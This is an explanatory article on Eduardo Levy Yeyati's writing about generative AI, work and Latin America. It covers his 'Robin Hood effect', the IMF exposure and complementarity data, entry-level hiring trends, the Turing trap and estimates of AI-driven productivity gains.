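# Eduardo Levy Yeyati's columns on generative AI, productivity and labor markets

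## The economist, his columns and the terms of the debate

Eduardo Levy Yeyati is an Argentine economist who writes for newspapers and magazines about generative AI (software that produces text, images and computer code on request), its effects on work, and how Latin America can use it. He trained as a civil engineer in Buenos Aires and earned a doctorate in economics at the University of Pennsylvania, according to Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires, where he is a full professor and founded a center for evidence-based policy. The university's *Seminario introductorio a la IA* lists his earlier posts, which include chief economist of Argentina's central bank, head of Latin American research at Barclays Capital, and financial adviser at the World Bank. He has also published three novels. He was a nonresident fellow at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington,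 and later returned as a senior fellow to lead a program on the future workforce, which prompted an interview titled *Opening paths to good jobs*. It is unclear whether he still holds a position there, since Americas Quarterly's *Eduardo Levy Yeyati* calls him a non-resident senior scholar, while Brookings' *Eduardo Levy Yeyati* lists him as a former nonresident senior fellow.

Levy Yeyati turned to AI late in his career. His CV on the website of Brookings (2016) lists banking, international finance and emerging markets ahead of labor markets among his specialties. In El Cronista's *El riesgo de quedar en offside laboral frente a la IA*, an interview online by April 2026, he said he came to the subject after noticing that much of what was happening to jobs had to do with technology. He was already writing about this before ChatGPT existed. Levy Yeyati (2020), in *Revolución digital y empleo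 en América Latina*, placed the region at an early stage of the digital revolution, with informal and precarious work widespread, and reviewed the employment, education and income policies that might spread the benefits. He still has those concerns, but generative AI has changed his view of whose jobs technology threatens.

### The writing, in order of date

Americas Quarterly, a magazine on politics and business in the Western Hemisphere, lists nineteen columns by Levy Yeyati. The eleven oldest are mostly about Argentina's economic troubles, and none has AI in its title. Of the eight published since mid-2024, five are about AI or data centers. The account below is based on those five, the book and a newspaper column.

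- By mid-June 2024: *Automatizados*, a book with the economist Darío Judzik, already a topic in La Nación's *La inteligencia artificial nos hará más humanos* (2024) on June 16.
- July 2024: *Why AI May Be Better for Latin America Than You Think*, on signs that the region may lose less from AI than earlier forecasts implied.
- Early 2025, in the months after the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek appeared: Americas Quarterly's *DeepSeek Reveals Latin America’s AI Crossroads*, with Soledad Guilera, on cheap AI as an opening and as a new dependence.
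- June 2025, a month after the Buenos Aires city election that it mentions: Americas Quarterly's *Regulating AI on Latin America’s Terms*, on writing rules to suit local conditions.
- August 2025, a month after the White House published its AI Action Plan: Americas Quarterly's *Latin America’s Opportunity in the AI Race*, on staying non-aligned between the United States and China.
- First half of 2026: Americas Quarterly's *Latin America’s Data Center Gold Rush*, on what host countries get from the investment boom.
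- July 12, 2026: Levy Yeyati (2026), in *La profecía que se devora a sí misma*, a column for the Buenos Aires daily La Nación on the limits of prediction.

Guilera directs the program on AI and public policy at Di Tella's School of Government. A note under the DeepSeek column credits DeepSeek and ChatGPT with helping to prepare it.

The July 2026 column, which stands apart from the policy pieces, begins with *Devs*, Alex Garland's television series about engineers who build a quantum computer able to simulate any moment of the past or future. Levy Yeyati objects to people who promise that AI's computing power will make the future perfectly predictable, and argues that freedom depends on uncertainty. He had opened the July 2024 column on a similar note, with the old joke, often credited to the physicist Niels Bohr, about how hard it is to predict the future. The same caution applies to his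 own forecasts, which he makes fairly often.

The January 2026 La Nación column *Inteligencia artificial, una oferta que no se puede rechazar* is easily mistaken for one of Levy Yeyati's because it covers a related subject, the lag between the supply of AI and its adoption by firms. Its author is the chief economist of the consulting company Accenture.

### The book

*Automatizados. Vida y trabajo en tiempos de inteligencia artificial* ("Automated: life and work in times of artificial intelligence") is a 256-page essay for general readers, published by Planeta. Judzik, the co-author, holds a doctorate in applied economics and was executive dean of Di Tella's School of Government when the book came out. Judzik and Levy Yeyati ask how technology will affect the chance of finding a good job, what will distribute income when work becomes scarce, whether there is any human work that machines cannot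 take over, and what people will do with their free hours.

According to La Voz de San Justo's *El fin del trabajo, tal como lo conocemos, es posible y probable*, they expect AI to reduce work overall, whereas earlier waves of machinery destroyed some work and created more. They think the technology could free people or divide them, depending on the conditions, and that automation has human limits. They also expect work to become unpaid rather than disappear. In the interview, Levy Yeyati guesses that people will keep doing some of what they now do in their jobs, but without a wage. He expects lasting demand for artists, artisans, teachers and carers, because people will still want, and pay for, what other humans make or do. The second chapter introduces the "Robin Hood effect", Levy Yeyati's name for AI narrowing the advantage of the most qualified workers over the less qualified. The third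 traces the worker's asset from muscle to routine to brain, and predicts that the next will be heart, meaning empathy and dealings with other people. The last discusses universal income and a life of leisure.

Judzik and Levy Yeyati call their position a "nuanced optimism", and it depends heavily on its conditions. Asked about leisure in the La Voz de San Justo interview, Levy Yeyati twice said that his answer depended on society first finding another way to provide the income people now earn by working. Without that, people would still lose paid work, but the pleasant half of the book's forecast would not follow. He has also acknowledged that such a book ages quickly, saying at Brookings that the revised edition would probably be almost a completely new book.

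### Interviews in La Nación

La Nación has published Levy Yeyati's columns and has also interviewed him about AI. An interview of November 3, 2024 covered the technology's economic importance. A week later the newspaper published a reply, *La inteligencia artificial descifrada* (2024), in which a professor at the Universidad de San Andrés tried to make several of the interview's points more precise, beginning with what artificial intelligence is.

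The October 3 interview by Sánchez Sorondo (2026), *Eduardo Levy Yeyati*, is largely about Argentina. Levy Yeyati, whose new novel is set in the crisis of 2001, contrasts the anger and anguish of that year with the indifference he sees now. On AI, he names alignment as the key. In AI research, the word means getting a system to pursue people's actual aims rather than a flawed approximation of them. In his policy columns, he mostly warns about other dangers, including dependence on foreign suppliers, models trained on other regions' data, and governments without the staff to audit them. He comes closer to alignment in the regulation column, where he singles out agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and act toward a goal, as a source of new risks that regulators must watch especially closely.

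### One job, taken apart

His argument about work uses a few terms from labor economics, which a single hypothetical job can illustrate. Suppose a wholesaler in Córdoba employs an accounts clerk for forty hours a week and then buys an AI system for its office.

| Task | Hours before AI | Hours after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Typing invoices into the ledger | 14 | 1 |
| Matching payments to the bank statement | 10 | 3 |
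| Writing to customers who pay late | 6 | 2 |
| Settling disputed bills by telephone | 6 | 6 |
| Deciding what to do with entries that make no sense | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 16 |

Each row is a *task*, a unit of work within a job. Technology usually takes over tasks before it takes over whole jobs, so a job title can remain after most of the work its holder used to do is gone. Levy Yeyati makes this point whenever an interviewer asks him which occupations will vanish. He told El Cronista that he would not say any will, only that people will probably have different tasks and work fewer hours. His example in the La Voz de San Justo interview is a physician who diagnoses better with AI and still attends to the patient in person.

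*Exposure* is the degree to which AI could do or change the tasks of a job. The clerk spends thirty of forty hours on tasks the system can speed up, so a simple measure would put exposure at three quarters. This figure doesn't measure the clerk's prospects, because a highly exposed worker may end up with a better job or no job.

That depends largely on *complementarity*, the case in which AI makes a worker more productive instead of replacing them. Corbacho (2024), in slides for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), defined it as the degree to which AI can enhance human tasks and raise labor productivity, and used three jobs to show how it differs from exposure. A street-corner mango seller has low exposure, a call-center receptionist has high exposure and low complementarity, and a doctor is high in both. The accounts clerk is probably closer to the receptionist, but the table doesn't settle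 this. After the change, a clerk does the old week's work in sixteen hours, which makes each hour two and a half times as productive. If the wholesaler had five clerks and its volume of business stays the same, it now needs eighty hours of clerical work a week, enough for two of them. If it uses the spare capacity to serve two and a half times as many customers, it needs all five. The software and the exposure are the same in both cases, but the number of jobs depends on demand for the firm's services, which can't be predicted from a list of tasks.

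Levy Yeyati has a rule of thumb for which tasks shrink. In the Brookings interview, he said that AI makes very effective use of knowledge people have documented in numbers, images and language, but fails to emulate knowledge that comes from practice. By this rule, AI can use the information in a clerk's invoices, but not the clerk's memory that one supplier always bills the freight twice in December, unless somebody writes it down. The rule's weakness is that firms that adopt AI have every reason to record more of what their staff know. He acknowledges that nobody yet knows where the technology will be once it matures.

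*Job polarization* is the loss of middle-skill jobs, such as accounts clerk, while high-skill and low-skill jobs grow as shares of employment. In an economy with 30 high-skill, 40 middle-skill and 30 low-skill jobs, the loss of ten clerks' jobs raises the share at each end from 30 to 33 percent, even with no new hiring. If the clerks then take low-skill jobs, such as courier work, they compete with the people already doing that work and push down its pay. Levy Yeyati opened the July 2024 column by describing this as the consensus of a few years earlier, when automation was expected to replace medium-skill jobs, depress wages at the bottom and widen the premium that skilled workers earn. He thinks generative AI has upset that consensus because it now competes with workers at more sophisticated tasks than the clerk's.

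The *labor share* is the part of national income paid to workers, as opposed to owners of capital. It can also be calculated for a single firm. Suppose the wholesaler adds 1 million pesos of value and pays 600,000 in wages, including 20,000 to each of its five clerks. It then lets three clerks go and raises the pay of the other two by a quarter. Total wages fall to 550,000. If output holds steady and the software costs almost nothing, labor's share drops from 60 to 55 percent, even though the two remaining clerks earn more. Levy Yeyati can therefore expect, in the same interview, that the jobs of the future will be fewer, more productive and better paid, and that labor's share will keep drifting down.

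*Informal work* is work outside labor contracts and social insurance. A bookkeeper who does the accounts of a dozen neighborhood shops for cash is one example. Her tasks are much like the clerk's, but she has no severance pay or pension contributions, and if the shopkeepers stop hiring her, no company announces a layoff. She may also encounter AI later, because informal businesses are typically small and lack the talent and scale that would make it viable, according to an IMF article reprinted by bne IntelliNews. More than half of all jobs in Latin America are informal, and more than two thirds are in Bolivia, Peru and Honduras. Informality is the main reason the IMF expects AI to affect a smaller share of jobs in the region than in the United States or Britain. Corbacho adds that informality also lowers the possible gains from AI.

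### Three disputes

Economists disagree about who gains and who loses from generative AI. If Levy Yeyati is right about the Robin Hood effect, managers have more to fear than their clerks, and regions with relatively few office jobs have less to fear than rich countries. The older consensus was the opposite on both points, and a region with low exposure may turn out to be excluded from the gains rather than safe.

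They also disagree about how quickly output per hour will rise and how many paid hours will remain. *Tecnólogos versus economistas* (Campanario, 2026), which La Nación ran a week before the column on prediction, describes a dispute between Silicon Valley, which forecasts radical change in the short term, and the many economists who think that forecast is wrong. Levy Yeyati agrees with the economists on timing, since he expects firms to take longer to reorganize than technologists predict. But he still expects paid hours to fall, and he warns of a "Turing trap", in which firms adopt inferior technology to cut labor costs without any gain in productivity.

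The third concerns Latin American governments, most of which don't have the money to build the whole technology themselves but would lose too much by ignoring it. They have to choose what to build at home, what to buy from American or Chinese companies and on what terms, and how much to regulate before they have the people to enforce the rules.

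## Which workers and countries gain or lose

Levy Yeyati once shared the view that automation would hit middle-skill jobs first. In the July 2024 column, he notes that the decline of personal-contact jobs and the growth of remote work and online shopping had worsened that trend.

According to an older article in Americas Quarterly, technological unemployment threatens Latin America as well as rich countries, because low- and medium-skilled workers doing routine tasks make up the core of the region's labor force. The article also mentions that computers could take over part of the work of physicians, accountants and programmers, though to a lesser extent than that of drivers.

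In the Brookings interview, Levy Yeyati used two forecasts to show how far opinion had moved. By his account, the World Bank predicted in 2016 that developing countries were the most exposed to substitution, and the IMF concluded the opposite from a similar study in 2024. He attributed the reversal to generative AI's ability to do more sophisticated tasks, which more people do in rich countries.

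### What the IMF measured

In the IMF study *Gen-AI*, Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) classified occupations in 142 countries by their exposure to AI and their complementarity with it. They measured exposure with an existing index that compares ten applications of AI, such as language modeling and image recognition, with 52 human abilities, and weights each ability by its importance in the job. They measured complementarity with a second index, built on a database of American occupations, that rates how reluctant a society would be to let AI do the job unsupervised. Jobs score higher if they involve critical decisions or if errors have grave consequences. Judges and clerical workers are both highly exposed, but few societies would let AI make rulings unsupervised, so the IMF economists expect AI to help judges and replace clerks.

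| Country group | Jobs with high exposure | Of which high complementarity | Of which low complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 60% | 27% | 33% |
| Emerging markets | 40% | 16% | 24% |
| Low-income countries | 26% | 8% | 18% |

*Shares of all employment, from Cazzaniga and colleagues.*

The first column supports Levy Yeyati's reversal, but the other two are less favorable to poor countries. The share of jobs at risk of replacement is less than twice as high in advanced economies as in low-income countries, while the share that AI is likely to improve is more than three times as high. A country can therefore lose less from AI and still fall behind. Levy Yeyati's column allows for this, since its subtitle includes both the good news and a warning that the region is poorly prepared.

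Of the four emerging economies that the IMF economists examined in detail, Brazil had the highest exposure, at 41 percent, and India had the lowest, at 26 percent. The economists assumed that people with the same job title do the same tasks everywhere, and they left out trade between countries. That omission matters for places that sell office work abroad. Cazzaniga and colleagues give the example of call centers in emerging markets, which could lose their business if AI made it cheaper for rich countries to handle the calls at home.

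### The Robin Hood effect

Levy Yeyati similarly argues that, within a country, workers with knowledge that took years to acquire lose some of their advantage if AI can supply it. *Reseña del libro Automatizados. Vida y trabajo en tiempos de inteligencia artificial* (2026) quotes the book as saying that AI makes workers more equal if it replaces intelligence and knowledge.

Suppose a novice in a support center handles 10 cases an hour and an expert handles 16, or 60 percent more. An AI assistant raises the novice's output by 30 percent, to 13 cases, and the expert's by 2 percent, to 16.3. Both are now more productive, but the expert's advantage has shrunk to about 26 percent.

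Levy Yeyati calls this a mixed blessing because he expects it to reduce both inequality among wage earners and labor's share of output. The same example shows how both can happen. Suppose the center earns 2 pesos per case and initially pays the worker 1 peso of that. The novice then makes 10 pesos an hour, the expert makes 16, and wages take half the revenue. If many people are willing to do the novice's job for 10 pesos an hour, the novice's pay needn't rise when output does. A case handled by the novice now costs the center 77 centavos in wages, and the center has little reason to pay an expert more than that per case, so the expert's wage drops to about 12.55 pesos an hour. Pay is more equal, but wages now take only 38 percent of revenue. If the center instead kept paying 1 peso per case, the pay gap would narrow just as much and labor's share wouldn't change. Whether labor's share falls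 therefore depends on the bargaining power of novices, which can't be inferred from the Robin Hood effect alone.

The best-known evidence that AI narrows the gap between less and more skilled workers comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a study of 5,179 customer-support agents at a software company, most of them in the Philippines. The company gave the agents an AI assistant that read their chats with customers and suggested replies, which they could use or ignore. Because agents received it at different times, the economists could compare those who had it with similar agents who were still waiting. Issues resolved per hour rose by 14 percent on average and by 34 percent among novice and low-skilled agents, while the most experienced and skilled agents gained almost nothing.

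The customer-support study is strong evidence that generative AI narrows gaps in output between workers, but it covers only one company and one kind of work, and it doesn't establish what happens to wages. Levy Yeyati may have had a different study in mind. He told Brookings that "a recent study" had shown benefits for relatively unskilled workers, which he thought could help developing countries leapfrog in productivity, but he didn't name it. The customer-support study fits that description, as does an experiment on professional writing that Noy and Zhang published in *Science* in 2023.

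### Whether the better paid gain more

The IMF study that Levy Yeyati cites for his ranking of countries gives less support to his ranking of workers. Cazzaniga and colleagues found that the risk of replacement is spread fairly evenly across income levels, unlike in earlier waves of automation, which threatened middle earners most. But the jobs AI is likely to improve are concentrated among higher earners, more so in emerging markets than in rich countries. If those workers capture the gains, AI would widen the gap that the Robin Hood effect is supposed to narrow.

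To see which force is stronger, the IMF economists simulated AI adoption in a model of the British economy. They assumed that labor's share of income would fall by 5.5 percentage points, as it did in Britain between 1980 and 2014, and varied how strongly AI complements skilled work. With weak complementarity, the best-paid workers lose labor income and wage inequality falls, much as Levy Yeyati expects. With strong complementarity, wage inequality rises, and total income falls by 2 percent for low earners while it grows by almost 8 percent at the top. If AI also raises productivity substantially, everyone gains, low earners by 2 percent and high earners by almost 14 percent. Top earners' total income rises in every version because they own most of the capital, and AI raises the return on it.

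This creates a difficulty for Levy Yeyati, who also told Brookings that generative AI is more complementary than people usually think. In the IMF model, strong complementarity removes the levelling effect. He could reply that the model assigns complementarity at the wrong level. The support agents who gained most from AI were the least skilled, but the IMF index treats everyone in an occupation alike, so it can't capture novices catching up with experts in the same occupation. Both findings could easily be true, with AI narrowing gaps within occupations and widening gaps between them.

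The IMF economists partly support him on developing countries. Their simulations suggest that in countries where incomes are already very unequal and the exposed workers are concentrated among top earners, AI could reduce wage inequality more than in Britain. Wealth inequality would also grow more than in Britain. The wage result again depends on complementarity.

The closest test for Latin America comes from CEDLAS, a research center at the Universidad Nacional de La Plata in Argentina. In *The Potential Distributive Impact of AI-driven Labor Changes in Latin America*, Ciaschi, Falcone and colleagues (2025) applied four exposure indices to household surveys from 14 countries. They found higher exposure among women, the young, the educated and formal workers. Exposure rises with education and pay on the two indices that mostly measure the overlap between a job and what AI can do. On the other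 two, which account for complementarity or for social and legal obstacles to automation, the increase flattens or even reverses at the top. The claim that the most qualified have the most to lose therefore depends partly on the choice of index.

The CEDLAS economists then simulated how household incomes would change if AI displaced workers and had no other effect. Poverty and inequality rose moderately. Levy Yeyati's Robin Hood effect would instead reduce inequality, probably because it compresses the wages of people who still have jobs, while a displaced worker loses a wage altogether and may fall from the middle of the distribution to the bottom. Ciaschi and colleagues call the simulation highly conjectural. Because it leaves out productivity gains, it is better read as an estimate of the harm from displacement alone than as a forecast for the region.

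### Fewer openings for beginners

Payroll data pose another problem for the idea that AI favors less experienced workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The economists found no comparable gap among older workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

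Employers adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young people who already had jobs in the most exposed occupations didn't start leaving or losing them more often. Their separation rate dropped by as much as the rate in the least exposed occupations, or more, and base pay barely diverged between the two groups.

It is uncertain how much of this AI caused. The most exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. In a national survey, the gap was only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. In favor of an AI effect, the gap kept widening after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer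 occupations. They present the figures as an early warning rather than an estimate of AI's effect, which seems right.

AI can narrow the gap between novices and experts who have jobs while leaving fewer openings for people who don't. Before AI, a support center with ten of the novices and ten of the experts from the earlier example handles 260 cases an hour. With AI, the ten experts handle 163, and eight novices are enough for the rest. If demand stays the same and the center keeps its experts, it doesn't need to replace the next two novices who leave. The remaining novices have nearly caught up with the experts and nobody has been laid off, but the center hires two fewer beginners than it would have without AI.

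But levelling also makes novices better value. A center that can get 13 cases an hour from a novice instead of 10 might hire more novices and let some experts go. Beginners probably lose out on a large scale only if AI does some of their work by itself instead of helping them do it. The payroll data fit this explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues classified occupations by how people use Anthropic's Claude for the tasks involved, and found that young workers' employment fell where people mostly delegate the task to the model, but didn't fall in the same way where they mostly use it as an aid.

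The best evidence that AI helps novices catch up with experienced workers comes from customer service, but employment of young workers there has fallen. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, plots employment by age for customer service representatives and one other occupation exposed to AI. Older workers' employment held fairly steady or grew in both, while young workers' employment fell. The assistant that made novices at one company a third more productive in 2020 and 2021 suggested replies, and later systems can do more of the job unaided.

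The IMF economists had warned that young graduates could find it harder to enter the labor market if clerical and similar jobs disappeared, because those jobs may serve as stepping stones to better ones. They also thought AI might let young workers gain experience faster, but this benefits only those who get hired.

### Experience, judgment and the diagnosis test

Levy Yeyati is less worried about experienced workers. He told Brookings that AI doesn't substitute for experience and judgment, and that practical knowledge is sometimes at least as important as documented knowledge. The payroll study offers some support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that entry-level employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge, which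 comes from practice. Only the result for mid-career and senior workers remains statistically significant after the researchers control for education.

In the customer-support study, by contrast, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond suggest that the assistant helped novices because it had learned the best agents' habits from records of their chats. Those habits were tacit knowledge, at least in the sense that nobody had written them down as rules, but the company had still captured them because the agents worked in writing. If this is right, experience protects workers only when their work leaves no record.

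One of Levy Yeyati's examples is a physician who diagnoses better with AI. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. 박 (2026) reported on the Korean news site iNews24, in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, that it works like a panel of AI doctors who propose diagnoses, debate them and weigh the likely value of each further test against its cost. The researchers compared the system with physicians on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Both had to ask questions and order tests before settling on an answer. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right in 83 percent of cases, against 36 percent for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

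Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, fairly objected that the 21 physicians in an earlier version of the study had worked without textbooks or colleagues, both of which doctors normally use. The 2026 study partly addressed this by allowing reference materials, which raised the physicians' score from 22 to 36 percent but closed less than a quarter of the gap. The comparison still includes only internists and general practitioners, and 박 relays a criticism from the technology site TechCrunch that hospitals would normally give such cases to specialists or a team.

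Much of what people call clinical judgment is choosing the next question, deciding whether a test is worth its price and knowing when to stop. The system clearly beat the generalists at these, so Levy Yeyati's claim about judgment is too strong. The results do less to undermine the part about practical experience, because the simulation hardly tests it. Somebody had already examined each patient and written up the findings. A written case can't show whether a system would notice that a patient is hiding how much he drinks, or get him to admit it. It also can't show whether patients would recover sooner. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) makes the same point about outcomes. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients, which should be more informative.

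Even a very good result there wouldn't necessarily put doctors out of work. In the IMF measure, society's wish to have a human make the decision protects them, and that wish can persist after doctors are no longer more accurate than AI. But the protection may not last equally long everywhere, because where trained doctors are scarce, the alternative to AI is often no doctor at all. Cazzaniga and colleagues expect the protection to weaken as AI becomes more accurate, and note that AI consultations may look attractive in low-income countries with few trained doctors.

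## Productivity, adoption and the hours of paid work

A diagnostic system that outperforms physicians in a simulation does not raise a hospital's output until the hospital changes who sees the patients, who orders the tests and who is responsible for mistakes. Levy Yeyati expects such changes to be slow, and he told Brookings that adoption so far is barely a preview. He expects the large effects to come once the technology stabilizes and firms reorganize production around it rather than treat it as an accessory, which he thinks will take longer than technologists predict.

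AI is usually compared with electricity. Factories gained little from electricity at first, according to the Inter-American Development Bank article *Will AI Boost Productivity—or Widen Inequality?* (2026). Many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the belts and shafts that carried power around the building. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

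Output per hour can even fall at first. Suppose a firm of 100 people has five of them spend a year redesigning its procedures around AI. The other 95 produce 5 percent less than the full staff did, while the firm pays for the same hours. If the new procedures then raise output by 20 percent, the firm makes up the loss in about three months. Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who co-wrote the customer-support and payroll studies, calls this pattern a J-curve, as explained in La Nación's January 2026 column on adoption.

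### The Turing trap

Firms can also use AI without reorganizing anything, by replacing staff with it wherever it is slightly cheaper. This temptation can lead to Levy Yeyati's Turing trap, in which inferior technology cuts costs without raising productivity.

This can happen when the firm's costs differ from the country's. Suppose a firm pays 1,000 pesos for an employee to handle a customer's complaint, 800 in wages and 200 in payroll taxes. A chatbot handles it equally well for 900 pesos of software and computing. The firm saves 100 pesos by switching, but if the employee then finds only informal work at the same pay, the treasury loses 200 and the country is 100 pesos worse off. Output per hour of labor still rises at the firm because it uses fewer hours, so "productivity" in Levy Yeyati's definition has to mean output from all inputs together. Employers pay no payroll taxes on informal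 workers, so in Latin America this version of the trap mostly threatens formal jobs.

The term comes from Brynjolfsson's essay *The Turing Trap* (2022), where it has a different meaning. The name refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. Brynjolfsson argued that AI built to imitate people tends to replace them, and that workers who are easy to replace lose economic and political bargaining power, including the power to change their situation. This can happen even when the AI is excellent, whereas Levy Yeyati's trap requires poor AI, so his idea is closer to what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so" automation. The two traps need different remedies because better technology would free a country from Levy Yeyati's trap but could push it further into Brynjolfsson's.

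### Small gains or rapid change

Some economists expect far less from AI than Levy Yeyati does. Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, made the best-known case for low expectations that year in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He took about 20 percent of tasks in the American economy as exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Early experiments suggested an average cost saving of about 14 percent on each of these tasks, so total productivity would rise by roughly 0.66 percent over the decade. La Nación rounds this to 0.1 percentage points a year and puts it at the bottom of the range of forecasts.

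The estimate is hard to dismiss because doubling any one of its inputs still gives a small result. Even if firms automated every exposed task, the gain would be just under 3 percent over ten years. It would be much larger only if AI did many more tasks, saved much more on each, or let firms produce in ways that a list of today's tasks doesn't include. Levy Yeyati relies mainly on the last of these possibilities.

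The highest estimate, cited in La Nación, comes from a November 2025 study by Anthropic. From 100,000 conversations with its model Claude, the company calculated that full adoption could add 1.8 points a year to American labor productivity, or almost 20 percent over a decade. Acemoglu used a different measure of productivity, but much of the gap probably arises because Anthropic estimated the effect of firms everywhere using the technology, whereas Acemoglu allowed for most of them finding it unprofitable.

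Technologists have good reason to think Acemoglu's numbers are out of date, because AI now does much more than it did in the experiments he relied on. The customer-support assistant of 2020 and 2021 only suggested replies to a human agent, while Microsoft's diagnostic system of 2026 chose its own questions and tests and outscored the physicians.

The technologists could also object to the comparison with electricity. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory, but an AI agent can rewrite a firm's software, sort its records and draft its new procedures. It can also use the email and spreadsheets the staff already use, so a firm might delegate work to it without rearranging much. If so, the lag should be shorter this time.

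The steps that AI can't speed up limit how fast a process can become. If a bank takes eight days to analyze a loan and two to get a manager's approval, an instant analysis cuts the wait from ten days to two, and better AI can't shorten it any more. Only the bank can decide to issue loans without the manager's approval. Levy Yeyati's claim that reorganization takes longer than technologists predict is therefore compatible with very fast progress in AI, but it would be wrong if firms quickly handed such decisions over to AI.

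### How firms and workers use AI

Much of the Argentine evidence comes from a survey that Levy Yeyati co-wrote, *Encuesta Nacional sobre Adopción de IA en Argentina* (Avenburg, Bendersky and colleagues, 2025). The survey, conducted for Di Tella's policy center and Fundar, an Argentine research organization, covered an online panel of 1,589 adults in August and September 2025. Of those with jobs, 27.5 percent were using generative AI for work or exploring its use. The share was 31.2 percent among registered employees and between 20 and 25 percent in other kinds of employment. The real figures are probably lower, because an online panel leaves out people without internet access.

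In an article on AI in Argentine companies, El Cronista reported that 71 percent of these workers use AI only to search for information, which Levy Yeyati compared to having "a sophisticated Google". The word "only" is a mistake, because respondents could name several uses and the survey's shares add up to 214 percent, or about two uses each. Of the same workers, 26.2 percent use AI to analyze data, 20.5 percent to automate office tasks and 11.5 percent to automate programming.

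The evidence better supports Levy Yeyati's claim that individuals, not employers, are driving adoption. Only 16 percent of workplace users report that their organization has an official AI strategy, and 6.2 percent that it pays for the tool. The *Encuesta Nacional sobre Adopción de IA en Uruguay* (2025), a sister survey by the same two institutions, found that one adult in five in Uruguay uses AI at work and that most of these users also report no official strategy. An employee with a free chatbot can write a report faster but can't decide that the report is no longer needed. Speaking to El Cronista, Levy Yeyati distinguished massive occasional use from efficient productive adoption, which he said is still distant. He thinks AI projects without executive backing, measurable goals and redesigned processes are a corporate fashion.

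The same article gives the insurer Life Seguros as an example of the alternative. The company built a system that reads the documents in a claim, estimates the chance of fraud, and either pays automatically or passes the case to an analyst. It expected the system to settle 15 percent of cases by itself and says it has reached 30 percent. The gain comes from removing analysts from simple claims, a change that an analyst using a chatbot could not have made alone.

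Such cases still seem to be rare. In July 2026, the IDB reported that around 80 percent of firms in Latin America and the Caribbean already use AI tools, but only 23 percent report economic benefits and 6 percent a significant impact. Many firms remain stuck in the pilot phase. According to official figures that La Nación cited in January 2026, 15 percent of US firms were using AI to produce goods and services, and 19 percent expected to within six months. Latin American firms are unlikely to use AI at five times the US rate, so the two figures probably measure different things or cover different kinds of firm. The gap between 80 and 6 percent is therefore more informative than the 80 percent itself.

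American studies also disagree about returns, partly because they measure them differently. La Nación contrasts a Wharton survey of more than 800 executives, 74 percent of whom saw positive returns on measures such as time saved, with an MIT Media Lab study in which 95 percent saw no clear effect on financial results or productivity within six to twelve months. Both findings can be right if employees save time that their employers haven't yet turned into extra sales or lower costs.

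### Fewer hours and a smaller share

Levy Yeyati predicts that once firms reorganize, they will need fewer paid hours, and that labor's share of income will keep drifting down. He gives no numbers for either prediction in the Brookings interview.

Suppose an economy produces 1,000 units in 1,000 hours of work, and workers receive 60 percent of the value. AI then raises output per hour by 20 percent, close to the gain Anthropic's estimate implies over a decade. Hourly pay rises by 10 percent and prices stay the same.

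| | Before AI | Demand rises 5% | Demand rises 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,250 |
| Output per hour | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Hours of work | 1,000 | 875 | 1,042 |
| Hourly pay | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Total wages | 600 | 577.5 | 687.5 |
| Labor share | 60% | 55% | 55% |

Hours fall by 12.5 percent if demand rises by only 5 percent, but with the same technology they grow by about 4 percent if demand rises by 25 percent. The forecast of fewer hours is therefore right only if demand grows more slowly than output per hour.

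Labor's share falls to 55 percent in both cases because it depends on hourly pay and productivity. It would stay at 60 percent only if hourly pay rose by 20 percent, as much as productivity. So Levy Yeyati could be right about either hours or the labor share and wrong about the other.

Levy Yeyati has reasons to expect weak demand. If more income goes to the owners of capital, who tend to save a larger share than workers, spending may lag behind output. In a single industry, lower prices can attract enough customers to keep all its workers busy, but this is less certain across a whole economy. But earlier technologies also raised output per hour, and in the long run people found enough new things to buy to keep most adults employed. Levy Yeyati and Judzik reject this precedent in *Automatizados*.

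In the Argentine survey by Avenburg and colleagues, 62.2 percent of workplace users said that with AI they do the same tasks in less time, and 26.9 percent said that they do more tasks. This is limited evidence, but if whole firms behaved like this, most of the gain would appear as saved hours rather than extra output. Avenburg and colleagues conclude that AI complements work rather than replacing it, but their workplace users would not include people whose employers had already replaced them with AI.

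A fall in hours also need not mean a fall in jobs. If hours fell by 12.5 percent, everyone could work 35 hours a week instead of 40 and earn 3.75 percent less, or one worker in eight could lose their job while the rest earn 10 percent more. Levy Yeyati sometimes writes of fewer jobs and sometimes of fewer hours, though the two would affect workers very differently.

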